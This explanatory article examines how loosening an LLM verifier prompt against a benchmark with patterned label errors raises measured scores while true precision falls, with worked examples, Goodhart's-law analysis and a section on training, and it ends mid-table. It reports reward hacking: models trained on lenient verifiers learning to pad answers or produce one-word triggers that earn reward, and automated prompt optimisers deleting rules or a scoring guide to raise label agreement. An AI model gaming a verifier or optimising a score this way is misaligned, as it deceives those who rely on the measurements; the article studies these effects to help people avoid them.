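# Loosening a verifier prompt to catch misses on a noisy benchmark, and how precision is lost

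## What a verifier prompt is and how it comes to be loosened

A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an item, such as an answer to a maths problem or a proposed code change. Some verifiers are ordinary software that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs a program against a set of tests. Many items have no key or tests, so developers often give a large language model written instructions for judging them, called the verifier prompt. A model used this way is also called a judge or grader.

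A typical verifier prompt describes the task, lists grounds for accepting and rejecting, and specifies the format of the verdict. It is easy to change because the model doesn't need retraining. A developer can edit a sentence and rerun the verifier, and many borderline verdicts may flip.

Verifiers have several uses, one of which is to reward a model in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of a method in which a model writes a batch of responses to each problem, a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The same verdicts can be used to choose among, say, twenty answers a model has written to one question. Verifiers can also help clean data. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), researchers had three language models relabel each example,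 took the majority vote, and then asked a person to review a sample of the doubtful cases. In code review, *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at Meta that helps decide which changes written by an AI agent go on to human reviewers.

Verifiers also grade other systems. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, used Grok 4.3 as the grader, with the verified answer and a worked solution in its prompt. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 2,634 of the responses and disagreed with Grok on 62. In 56 of those it accepted an answer that Grok had rejected, so two capable judges can differ in strictness even on exam questions with known answers.

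Using an LLM judge costs less than testing an agent directly, and is sometimes safer. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, point out that the definitive test of a customer-service agent in a live system would require issuing the refund, which people don't want to do just to grade the agent. But users tend to forget that the judge can err. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either take a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections to it.

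### The benchmark and the four outcomes

Developers measure how often a verifier is right by testing it on a labelled benchmark, a set of items each marked "correct" or "wrong". People can write the labels by hand. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) scored 540 model outputs by hand and tuned a judge's prompt to match those scores. It checked the result on a held-out set, another 108 hand-scored outputs that were not used in the tuning. Labels can also come from ordinary work. Shahidi and colleagues counted a code change as correct if engineers merged it and as wrong if they abandoned it. This requires no extra labelling, but it mislabels sound changes that engineers abandon because they duplicate somebody else's.

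Comparing the verdicts with the truth gives four possible outcomes. The counts below come from *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), which tested judges of merge resolutions, the edits that reconcile two programmers' conflicting changes to the same code. They cover one sample of only twenty, with human labels used as the truth.

| | Item is correct | Item is wrong |
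|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 15 right acceptances (true positives) | 2 wrong acceptances (false positives) |
| Verifier rejects | 1 miss (false negative) | 2 right rejections (true negatives) |

Five quantities follow from such a table.

- Precision is the share of accepted items that are correct: here 15 of 17, or 88%.
- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts: 15 of 16, or 94%.
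- The wrong-acceptance rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts: 2 of 4, or 50%.
- The base rate is the share of correct items among all the items: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR/(P + R): here 0.91. Right rejections do not enter into it.

Four wrong items are far too few to estimate the wrong-acceptance rate reliably, but the sample shows that precision can be high even when that rate is high. This judge accepted half of the wrong resolutions and still had a precision of 88%, because most of the resolutions were correct. If only 20 of 100 items were correct, a judge with the same recall and wrong-acceptance rate would accept about 19 of the correct items and 40 of the 80 wrong ones, and its precision would be about 32%.

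An acceptance is the verdict that somebody acts on. For a maths grader, that verdict is "this answer is correct", and a wrong acceptance gives credit to a bad answer. For a tool that screens bug reports, it is "this is a real bug", and a wrong acceptance sends an engineer to look for a bug that does not exist. Precision is calculated the same way in both cases.

Papers differ on which verdict counts as positive. Quinn and colleagues use "false pass" for a judge certifying an agent's failed run, which treats a pass as the positive verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that look for faults in transaction agents, counts the same kind of error, a missed fault, as a false negative. Advice to "raise recall" therefore means passing more runs in the first setting and flagging more faults in the second.

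The table of outcomes depends on whether each item is actually correct, but a benchmark supplies only labels, which can be wrong. Precision computed from labels (benchmark precision) can therefore differ from precision computed from the truth (true precision). A miss on a benchmark is a rejection of an item labeled "correct". If that label is wrong, the verifier was right to reject the item, and the miss is only apparent.

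In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the judge looked for errors in answers, while the labels recorded only whether an answer had repeated one planted false claim. Human reviewers checked 25 flags that the labels counted as false alarms and confirmed none as false alarms. The judge had caught some other error in 22 cases, two were label mistakes, and one was unclear. The reviewers also checked nine apparent misses and confirmed six.

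Errors in the labels are called label noise. Noise is random if every item in a class is equally likely to be mislabeled, as when a tired annotator makes occasional mistakes. It is patterned if the errors are concentrated in items that share a feature. Patterned noise is more dangerous for a prompt writer, because a written instruction can match the pattern.

### The steps of a loosening episode

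Loosening is any change to the prompt that makes the verifier accept more, whether or not it gets better at telling right from wrong. It usually starts from the reasonable complaint that the verifier rejects correct answers. In the main test of the merge-conflict judge, on 292 items, the judge accepted 117 correct resolutions and no wrong ones, but rejected 64 correct ones, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 64.6%. The study kept the judge as it was and treated its scores as a conservative lower bound. A developer who wanted more acceptances would see 64 errors, all of them correct resolutions the judge had rejected, and each would be a reason to relax the prompt. A list of errors would leave out the 111 wrong resolutions that the judge rightly rejected, which are the reason to keep the prompt as it is.

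Such complaints usually have some basis. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these had some difference of language, formatting or notation.

From there the work tends to go as follows.

1. The developer runs the current prompt over the benchmark and lists the misses.
2. For each miss, or each group of similar ones, the developer reads the verifier's stated reason for rejecting and writes an instruction that excuses the item.
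3. The developer reruns the verifier with the new prompt on the same benchmark.
4. The version with the higher score stays.
5. The developer goes back to the first step, until the score stops rising or patience runs out.

Three invented examples show the kind of edit that the second step produces.

| Before | After | The miss behind the edit | What else now gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject if any step is unsupported." | "Accept if the main point is right." | A sound proof that skipped an obvious step | A proof whose missing step is false |
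| "Reject if the final answer differs from the reference." | "Ignore differences in units, rounding or notation." | "50 cm" where the reference has "0.5 m" | "0.5 km" where the reference has "0.5 m" |
| "Report a bug only if you can name an input that triggers it." | "Report a bug if the code looks likely to fail." | A real crash that depended on rare timing | Odd-looking code that works |

Each new line makes the verifier accept the item it was written for, but it also applies to every other item the verifier receives, and the developer wrote it without looking at those. The items that the old prompt rejected and the new one accepts form the newly accepted set. Whether the edit was good depends on which items are in this set, but none of the five steps requires anyone to read them.

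A program can run the same loop unattended. In Shahidi and colleagues' version, each round measures how well the judge's verdicts on about 125 code changes agree with the labels, corrected for chance agreement. A language model then reviews every disagreement, with the judge's reasoning next to the label, and proposes edits. A second call applies them to the prompt under a length limit. After at most five rounds, the program uses a separate set of labelled changes to choose among the prompt versions.

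This loop doesn't inherently favour acceptance, because it works from disagreements of both kinds. The drift towards acceptance starts when the developer works from the misses alone. The loop's designers worried about a judge that rejects everything, so they required every new reason to fail a change to come with a reason to pass one. On 43 recent changes, their new prompt accepted 29 where the old one had accepted 24, and wrong acceptances fell from 12 to 11, according to the labels. This loosening was apparently an improvement, although 26 of the 43 changes had also been used to select the prompt. Quinn and colleagues also rewrote a judge's instructions to match known outcomes, and their judge passed three fewer failed runs than a generic one did.

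The effect of loosening a prompt also depends on which errors the verifier already makes. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, whereas language models doing the same job tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of agents that operate computers, found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for the strongest judges. Such judges do miss correct work, but they already err more often by accepting wrong work, and a looser prompt will add to those errors.

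Sapkota and Murshed (2026) document a case from exam marking in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*. They first gave six language models a strict marking prompt, saw that the models sometimes deducted points too harshly, and added a "liberal" prompt that gave credit for valid ideas in imperfect form. The marks are points rather than accept-or-reject verdicts, but verifier prompts are loosened in the same way. Measured against human marks, the average error fell for all six models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended, the error on the exam total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation between its totals and the human ones also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. Raising every student's mark by the same amount would have reduced the error without changing the correlation. So besides correcting a harsh average, the liberal prompt changed which students came out ahead, and on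 this evidence for the worse. With 28 exams, some of the drop in correlation could be chance.

A wrong label can by itself cause a verifier prompt to be loosened. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a verifier, an AI agent that checked contracts for policy breaches. A fault in the software that imported the labels had marked some defective contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent rightly rejected that contract, but the benchmark counted the rejection as an error. An automated optimiser then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised agreement with the labels but left the agent with no instruction to look for missing tax clauses.

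### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, a name from monetary economics. In the early 1970s central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line".

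*What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June, but a government that restricted ring sales would not prevent many marriages.

The better-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", according to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's open-scholarship glossary.

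A verifier prompt's benchmark score, whether recall, F1, or plain agreement with the labels, stands in for the verifier's ability to separate correct items from wrong ones in actual use. A higher score is fair evidence of a better verifier as long as nobody chooses prompts by their score. Once people do, a prompt can also win by fitting the mistakes and peculiarities of that particular benchmark. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories until it matched the engineers' scores 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 the same prompt matched 51.9%. The comparison is a little uneven because a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores, but the 80% was plainly a poor guide to the judge's accuracy. Leniency did not cause the gap, since most of the edits in that project made the judge stricter.

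When someone loosens a verifier prompt, the answers under review stay the same and the verifier changes to suit the benchmark. Most discussions of Goodhart's law in AI concern a different case, in which the model under evaluation changes to suit a fixed verifier. For example, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V and Gandhudi, 2026) reports that models learned during training to pad their answers for a lenient verifier.

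In an early prototype of Wahi's, an optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the surrounding software gave every reply a default of 3 out of 5. That happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the placeholder as the best prompt so far.

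## How a benchmark score rises while precision falls

This section uses an invented example. A verifier grades 1,000 answers to physics exercises, of which 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. A script labelled an answer "correct" if its number matched the answer key, and people labelled the rest. The script ignored units, so 35 wrong answers, such as "0.5 km" where the key has "0.5 m", are labelled "correct". All the other labels are right.

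Prompt A tells the verifier to reject an answer with the wrong unit. The developer runs it, finds that many of the misses involve units, and creates prompt B by adding the line from the earlier table of edits that excuses differences in units, rounding and notation.

| Answers | Number | Label | Accepted under prompt A | Accepted under prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | correct | 270 | 276 |
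| Right number, wrong unit | 35 | correct | 1 | 28 |
| Wrong in some other way | 665 | wrong | 13 | 21 |
| All | 1,000 | | 284 | 325 |

The new line recovers six correct answers. It also lets through 27 more answers with the wrong unit and eight with other errors, such as careless rounding.

F1 is twice the number of correct acceptances divided by the sum of all acceptances and all correct items. The benchmark labels 335 items as correct, so prompt A scores 2 × 271/(284 + 335) = 0.876 and prompt B scores 2 × 304/(325 + 335) = 0.921. Only 300 items are actually correct, so the true scores are 2 × 270/(284 + 300) = 0.925 for A and 2 × 276/(325 + 300) = 0.883 for B. Switching from A to B therefore raises the measured F1 by more than four points while lowering the true F1 by about four.

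| Measure | A, by the labels | B, by the labels | A, in truth | B, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.4% | 93.5% | 95.1% | 84.9% |
| Recall | 80.9% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| F1 | 0.876 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.883 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 92.3% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 92.7% |

Switching from F1 to plain agreement with the labels would not have helped, because agreement rises too. Even a developer who tracks precision separately gets little warning. True precision drops by ten points, but benchmark precision drops by only two, which looks acceptable in exchange for ten more points of recall. Wrong acceptances rise from 14 to 49, but 27 of the 35 additional ones are labeled correct in the benchmark.

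The damage is clearer in the newly accepted set. If prompt B keeps everything that A accepted, this set has 41 answers, of which 33 are labeled correct but only six are correct. Someone checking these answers against the key would notice the problem within minutes, but the overall score combines them with 284 answers for which nothing has changed.

A prompt can make a verifier accept more answers without making it better at telling right from wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on a judge whose prompt contained sample verdicts, keeping the answers under review fixed and varying only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the samples. With mostly "yes" samples, the measured accuracy of the answers rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another, but the judge agreed no better with human graders. An equal tilt towards "no" had no comparable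 effect. The inflated score in that experiment was the evaluated system's, while in the physics example it is the verifier's, but in both cases the extra acceptances don't come from better judgement.

### What the list of misses contains

Prompt A has 64 misses on the benchmark, but only 30 are real. The other 34 answers have the wrong unit and were mislabeled, so more than half of the errors the developer set out to fix were in the labels.

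The general share is easy to derive. Let π be the base rate, r the verifier's true recall, e the share of wrong items that carry the label "correct", and a the share of those mislabelled items that the verifier accepts. Out of all items, a fraction π(1 − r) are real misses and a fraction (1 − π)e(1 − a) are apparent ones. The share of misses that are label errors is therefore

(1 − π)e(1 − a) / [(1 − π)e(1 − a) + π(1 − r)].

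For prompt A this gives 0.034/(0.034 + 0.030), or 53%. The formula assumes that no correct item is labeled "wrong". If some are, they drop out of the list of misses, and the share of label errors rises slightly.

Only the second term in the denominator depends on recall, and it shrinks as the verifier improves. With the other numbers unchanged, the list looks like this:

| True recall | Real misses | Label errors among the misses | Share that are label errors |
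|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 34 | 36% |
| 90% | 30 | 34 | 53% |
| 97% | 9 | 34 | 79% |
| 99% | 3 | 34 | 92% |

A list of misses thus goes from a good guide to a bad one as the verifier improves. Early in a project, most of the listed misses are real mistakes by the verifier, and the developer learns to trust the list. If the developer keeps trusting it later, most of the resulting edits will fit the prompt to label errors. A low base rate makes this worse, because there are more wrong answers to mislabel as correct and fewer correct answers to miss. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were correct, and everything else about prompt A stayed the same, about 90% of its misses would be label errors.

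This can happen even when a benchmark doesn't have unusually many wrong labels. In the example, 3.5% of the labels are wrong, while Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions are wrong in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems.

The label errors are also easier to act on than the real misses. Thirty real misses may have a dozen causes, each needing its own instruction. The 34 answers with the wrong unit have one cause, and a single line in the prompt makes the verifier accept nearly all of them. A developer who groups the misses and works on the largest group first will start with these 34 answers.

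### The same errors spread at random

Suppose instead that the script had mislabelled 35 of the 700 wrong answers at random. The verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers under prompt A and 7% under prompt B, so on average it would accept 0.7 of the 35 mislabelled answers under A and 2.45 under B. Benchmark F1 then correctly falls from 2 × 270.7/(284 + 335) = 0.875 under A to 2 × 278.45/(325 + 335) = 0.844 under B. Benchmark precision falls from 95.3% to 85.7%, close to the true drop.

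Both versions have the same number of wrong labels, and each prompt behaves the same way in both. About 34 of A's misses are still label errors. But these mislabelled answers have nothing in common except being wrong, so any instruction that makes the verifier accept them will also make it accept other wrong answers at about the same rate, and the benchmark counts 95% of those other answers as errors.

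Researchers call random noise of this kind class-conditional. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats the more general case, in which the chance of an error can also depend on the item itself, as it does with patterned noise. Gupta and Joshi divide verifier errors similarly, and conclude from their survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

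A common way to check a benchmark's robustness is to flip some labels at random and see whether the conclusions hold. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering many countries, ran this check 1,000 times at error rates based on observed disagreement, and in some runs at higher rates. The ranking of models hardly changed, and its correlation with the original averaged between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias, which matters in the physics example. Random flips there would have left prompt A ahead of prompt B, and a developer could have taken that as proof that a few wrong labels do no harm.

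Real label errors tend to be patterned, because most of them come from a procedure. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious benchmark items, then inspected them by hand. The most common source of mislabelling was the way the benchmark had been built. Format checks, older automatic judges and templates had marked a response as correct because it met the construction rule, even where it was not the better answer. In one benchmark, a template paired a response forced to be brief with a detailed one containing a planted flaw. The brief response was labelled as better, though its brevity could be a worse fault than the flaw. Errors were also copied from an older dataset into newer ones, sometimes in many variants of the same item. In both cases the mistakes share a feature, as the 35 unit errors do.

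Labels written by a language model have their own pattern of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to judge other models' answers and compared the verdicts with the true answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. If such a judge labels a benchmark, the wrong labels will cluster on the mistakes it shares with other models. A verifier built on a related model can then gain points by relying on its own first guess.

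### What survives random noise

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies class-conditional noise, in which labels are flipped at random, with one probability for correct items and another for wrong ones. It proves that a count of disagreements with the noisy labels, suitably weighted for those two probabilities, increases linearly with the true error rate, so the classifier with the lower weighted count also makes fewer real errors. In the random version of the example, where 5% of wrong items and no correct ones have a flipped label, each miss gets a weight of 0.475 and each wrong acceptance 0.525. A plain count of disagreements therefore gives wrong acceptances slightly too little weight, even in this mild case.

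Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, found that the balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the wrong-acceptance rate, needs no such adjustment. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (TPR − FPR), known as Youden's index or J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe J as a checker's net ability to tell right items from wrong ones. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that accepts wrong items at a higher rate than right ones.

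The result takes only a few lines to derive. Let α be the share of wrong items among those labelled "correct", and β the share of correct items among those labelled "wrong". If the mislabelled items are a random draw from their class, the verifier accepts them at the same rate as the rest of that class. Then

benchmark TPR = (1 − α) × TPR + α × FPR,

benchmark FPR = β × TPR + (1 − β) × FPR,

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

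benchmark J = (1 − α − β) × J.

As long as α + β is below 1, random noise shrinks every verifier's J by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In the example, α is 35/335 and β is 0, so the factor is 0.896. Prompt A's true J of 0.880 becomes 0.788 on the benchmark, and prompt B's true J of 0.850 becomes 0.761.

Menon and colleagues also tested the result by training classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels. On images of handwritten digits, flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other raised the balanced error only from 3.63% to 4.06%. On a set of spam emails, the error rose more, from 6.93% to 10.52%. Training with heavy noise takes more examples to reach the same accuracy.

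With the original, patterned errors, benchmark J rises from 0.789 to 0.876 and ranks the prompts in the wrong order. The derivation fails at the term α × FPR because Prompt B accepts 7% of wrong answers overall but 80% of the mislabelled ones. This adds about eight points to its benchmark TPR, where random noise would have added less than one. Neither a better formula nor knowing how many labels are wrong solves this. Gupta and Joshi report a similar failure in training, where a method for correcting noisy rewards did not work on wrong labels that followed the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

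F1 lacks the protection that J has under random noise. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is essentially the only measure a developer can optimise on noisy labels without knowing anything about the noise. If a different edit to prompt A adds 20 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, with the 35 label errors again spread at random, true F1 falls from 0.925 to 0.921 and precision from 95.1% to 87.9%, but benchmark F1 rises from 0.875 to 0.878. The reversal is small and happens only within a narrow range of edits.

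Precision can fall while F1 rises even when every label is right. An edit that adds 15 correct answers and 15 wrong ones to prompt A's acceptances lifts true F1 from 0.925 to 0.928 and lowers precision to 90.8%. F1 rises whenever the fraction of added acceptances that are correct exceeds half the current F1, regardless of how much harm a wrong acceptance does in use. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the application, and it may be for a search tool whose user checks every result.

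Apart from luck on a small benchmark, a harmful loosening can look like progress only if the score penalizes wrong acceptances too lightly or the label errors follow a pattern. Otherwise the score falls on average, as it did when the 35 errors were random. A developer can correct the penalty by choosing another score, but has to go back to the items to find a pattern in the errors.

### The same prompts at a lower base rate

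In the example, 30% of the answers are correct, but verifiers often work where correct items are much rarer, such as when screening possible bugs in a large codebase. If only 5% of items are correct, 1,000 items contain 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones. At the same acceptance rates as before, Prompt A accepts 45 of the correct items and 19 of the wrong ones, for a precision of about 70%. Prompt B accepts 46 correct items and about 67 wrong ones, for a precision of about 41%. The looser prompt finds one more correct item but accepts about 48 more wrong ones.

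On the benchmark, B's true precision was still 85%, which many teams would accept, but at the lower base rate most of the items it accepts are wrong. The prompts are the same, and J is also unchanged because the two rates used to calculate it don't depend on how common correct items are.

That makes J a useful measure of discrimination but a poor guide to precision when correct items are rare. Suppose a third prompt accepted 96% of correct items and 7% of wrong ones. Its J would be 0.89, slightly better than A's 0.88, but at a 5% base rate its precision would be only 42%. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of wrong acceptances, but with 19 wrong items for every correct one, the latter represents 19 times as many items. So J, too, can give wrong acceptances too little weight, despite its immunity to random noise.

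The calculation also assumes that wrong answers in use resemble those on the benchmark, where one in twenty had the right number but the wrong unit. If one in five had this error in use, prompt B would accept about 19% of all wrong answers, and its precision at the 5% base rate would drop to about 21%. Prompt A's precision would stay near 69% because it rejects nearly all unit errors. When an instruction is fitted to a pattern in the labels, the verifier's precision can change with how often that pattern occurs.

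### Which kind of Goodhart's law this is

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare. If the goal is true F1, the change from prompt A to prompt B is an example of the strong form. If the goal were recall alone, the change would be an improvement, because recall rose from 90% to 92%.

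*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) instead classifies cases by mechanism. It describes four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break, and notes that they often occur together. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) points out that this classification separates the cases without fully formalising the law. The classification is still useful here because the variants call for different remedies. In the example, the measure is benchmark F1 and the goal is true F1.

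In the **regressional** variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same thing happens whenever a developer tries many prompts and keeps the best, so the winning score usually overstates how good the verifier is. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. But in their simple model, where the noise is independent of the goal, a higher score still predicts a better verifier, though by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, because one can discount the scores by the expected noise. Discounting the scores of A and B in the same proportion would still leave B ahead, so this variant explains only part of the case.

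In the **extremal** case, pushing the measure up leads into a region where its relation to the goal no longer holds. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the goal equals the measure plus a constant, and the constant is different above some threshold. The example partly fits this model. True F1 is 0.049 above benchmark F1 for prompt A and 0.038 below it for prompt B. Among prompts that reject nearly all the unit errors, the benchmark understates quality by about the same amount and ranks the prompts reasonably well. This stops once prompts begin to accept those errors.

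A verifier that made no mistakes would score 2 × 300/(300 + 335) = 0.945 on this benchmark, so a verifier can score higher only by accepting mislabelled answers. One with a perfect benchmark score of 1 would have a true precision of 89.6%. Prompt B lost precision at a score of 0.921, well below 0.945, so an extreme score did not cause the problem. The extremal variant better describes what would happen if a developer kept pushing the score up.

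In the **causal** case, which is the closest fit, someone intervenes to raise the measure, and the intervention breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Similarly, among prompts that nobody has tuned, accepting more of the items labelled "correct" is a sign of recognising correct answers. The developer in the example wrote a line specifically to excuse the items on the list, so accepting them was no longer a sign of that ability.

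Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "metric manipulation" for the purest form of this, as when a teacher changes the grades without changing what the pupils know. The new line in the prompt also makes the verifier worse, because it applies to every later answer. An edit should therefore be judged on items that weren't used to write it. If those items come from the same faulty script, they will contain the same unit errors and the edit will raise the score on them too, so their labels need an independent check.

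In the **adversarial** variant, another agent with its own goals acts on the measure. The example doesn't fit this variant, because the 1,000 answers were fixed and nobody wrote them with prompt B in mind. An automated prompt optimiser, like the one in Wahi's account that deleted the tax rules, comes closer. It resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's "Cobra effects", in which a regulator rewards an agent for improving the measure, though the optimiser's only goal was the one its developers gave it, to raise the score. The adversarial variant becomes a serious concern once a model trains on prompt B's verdicts, because the model can then earn reward by giving the right number with any unit.

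## What wrong acceptances do to training and selection

A wrong acceptance makes one grade wrong when a verifier is grading a finished set of answers, but if the verdicts are used to train a model, it also changes the answers the model writes next.

### From verdicts to learning

Most of the experiments below train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something close to it. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training program computes a score for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the answers get the same verdict, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

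Suppose the verifier's errors are random within each class. Correct answers then earn an average reward equal to the TPR, and wrong answers earn an average equal to the FPR. Subtracting the group average lowers both by the same amount, so the gap between them is still TPR − FPR, or J. After the division, the strength of the learning signal is

J/σ, with σ = √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. Rad and colleagues derive this and follow its consequences over a whole training run. If J is positive, correct answers gain ground. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. In their model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and noise only makes the journey longer. At J = 0.5 it takes roughly twice as many steps.

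They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on programming problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. The order is as predicted, but the runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The prediction of equal final accuracy fails when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, as it often does, because the final accuracy then depends on J.

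Under this theory, replacing prompt A with prompt B in the physics example would do little harm, because J falls from 0.88 to 0.85 and J/σ on the original answers falls by about 7%. The theory assumes that errors are random, but most of B's wrong acceptances share one feature.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Training favours whichever kinds of answer the verifier accepts more often than average. The acceptance rates in the example look like this when split by kind:

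| Kind of answer | Accepted under A | Accepted under B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 92% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 3% | 80% |
| Wrong in some other way | 2% | 3% |
| All answers | 28% | 33% |

Prompt A accepts answers with the wrong unit far less often than the average answer, so training would make them rarer. Prompt B accepts them far more often than average, so training would at first make them more common. Later, once most of the model's answers pass, training would discourage wrong-unit answers, but only weakly. Getting the unit right raises the acceptance rate by 87 points under A and by 12 under B.

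Accepting answers with wrong units does limited damage, because the model still has to get the number right. A shortcut that needs no physics is more dangerous, even if the verifier accepts it less often than correct answers. If a model's genuine attempts to solve a problem succeed 30% of the time, they earn an average reward of about 0.28 under prompt A. A shortcut that passes 80% of the time earns 0.8, so training will favour it even if the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions.

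Measuring J before training does not reveal this. If one in a thousand wrong answers uses the shortcut, the shortcut adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the FPR. Once training has made the shortcut common, the FPR on the model's own answers can approach 80%.

Gupta and Joshi call a wrong acceptance exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Their clearest evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues (2026), who planted wrong acceptances in a checker for arithmetic problems. A one-word trigger cut the share of problems solved from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another trigger, the share was 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked the extra reward a trigger earned multiplied by how often the model produced it before training.

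Not every patterned error is exploitable. In another case Gupta and Joshi describe, weak software tests passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points, and the wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. Patterned errors can also do harm without being exploitable. When the wrong reference answers were the model's own typical mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

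### Training on recall alone

The experiment closest to loosening a verifier to catch misses comes from Arunkumar V and Gandhudi, who built a task in which software can calculate the true reward exactly. The model sees a request, such as an AI agent asking to use a tool, and a decision to allow or block it. It must explain which features of the request led to the decision. Ten features describe each request, so a program can check all 124,416 possible combinations and list every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is the F1 of the cited features, which combines precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

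The researchers then introduced flaws into this verifier in several ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each flawed version for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every answer, but its scores were not used in training. Two of the flawed versions did not penalize citing too many features. A recall-only verifier rewarded the model for including the relevant features and ignored irrelevant ones. A sufficiency verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient.

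The model started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 test cases from policies it never trained on. The final scores are below, with two numbers where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Average features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838; 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667; 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 |
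| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678; 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3; 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Decision only, reasons ignored | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
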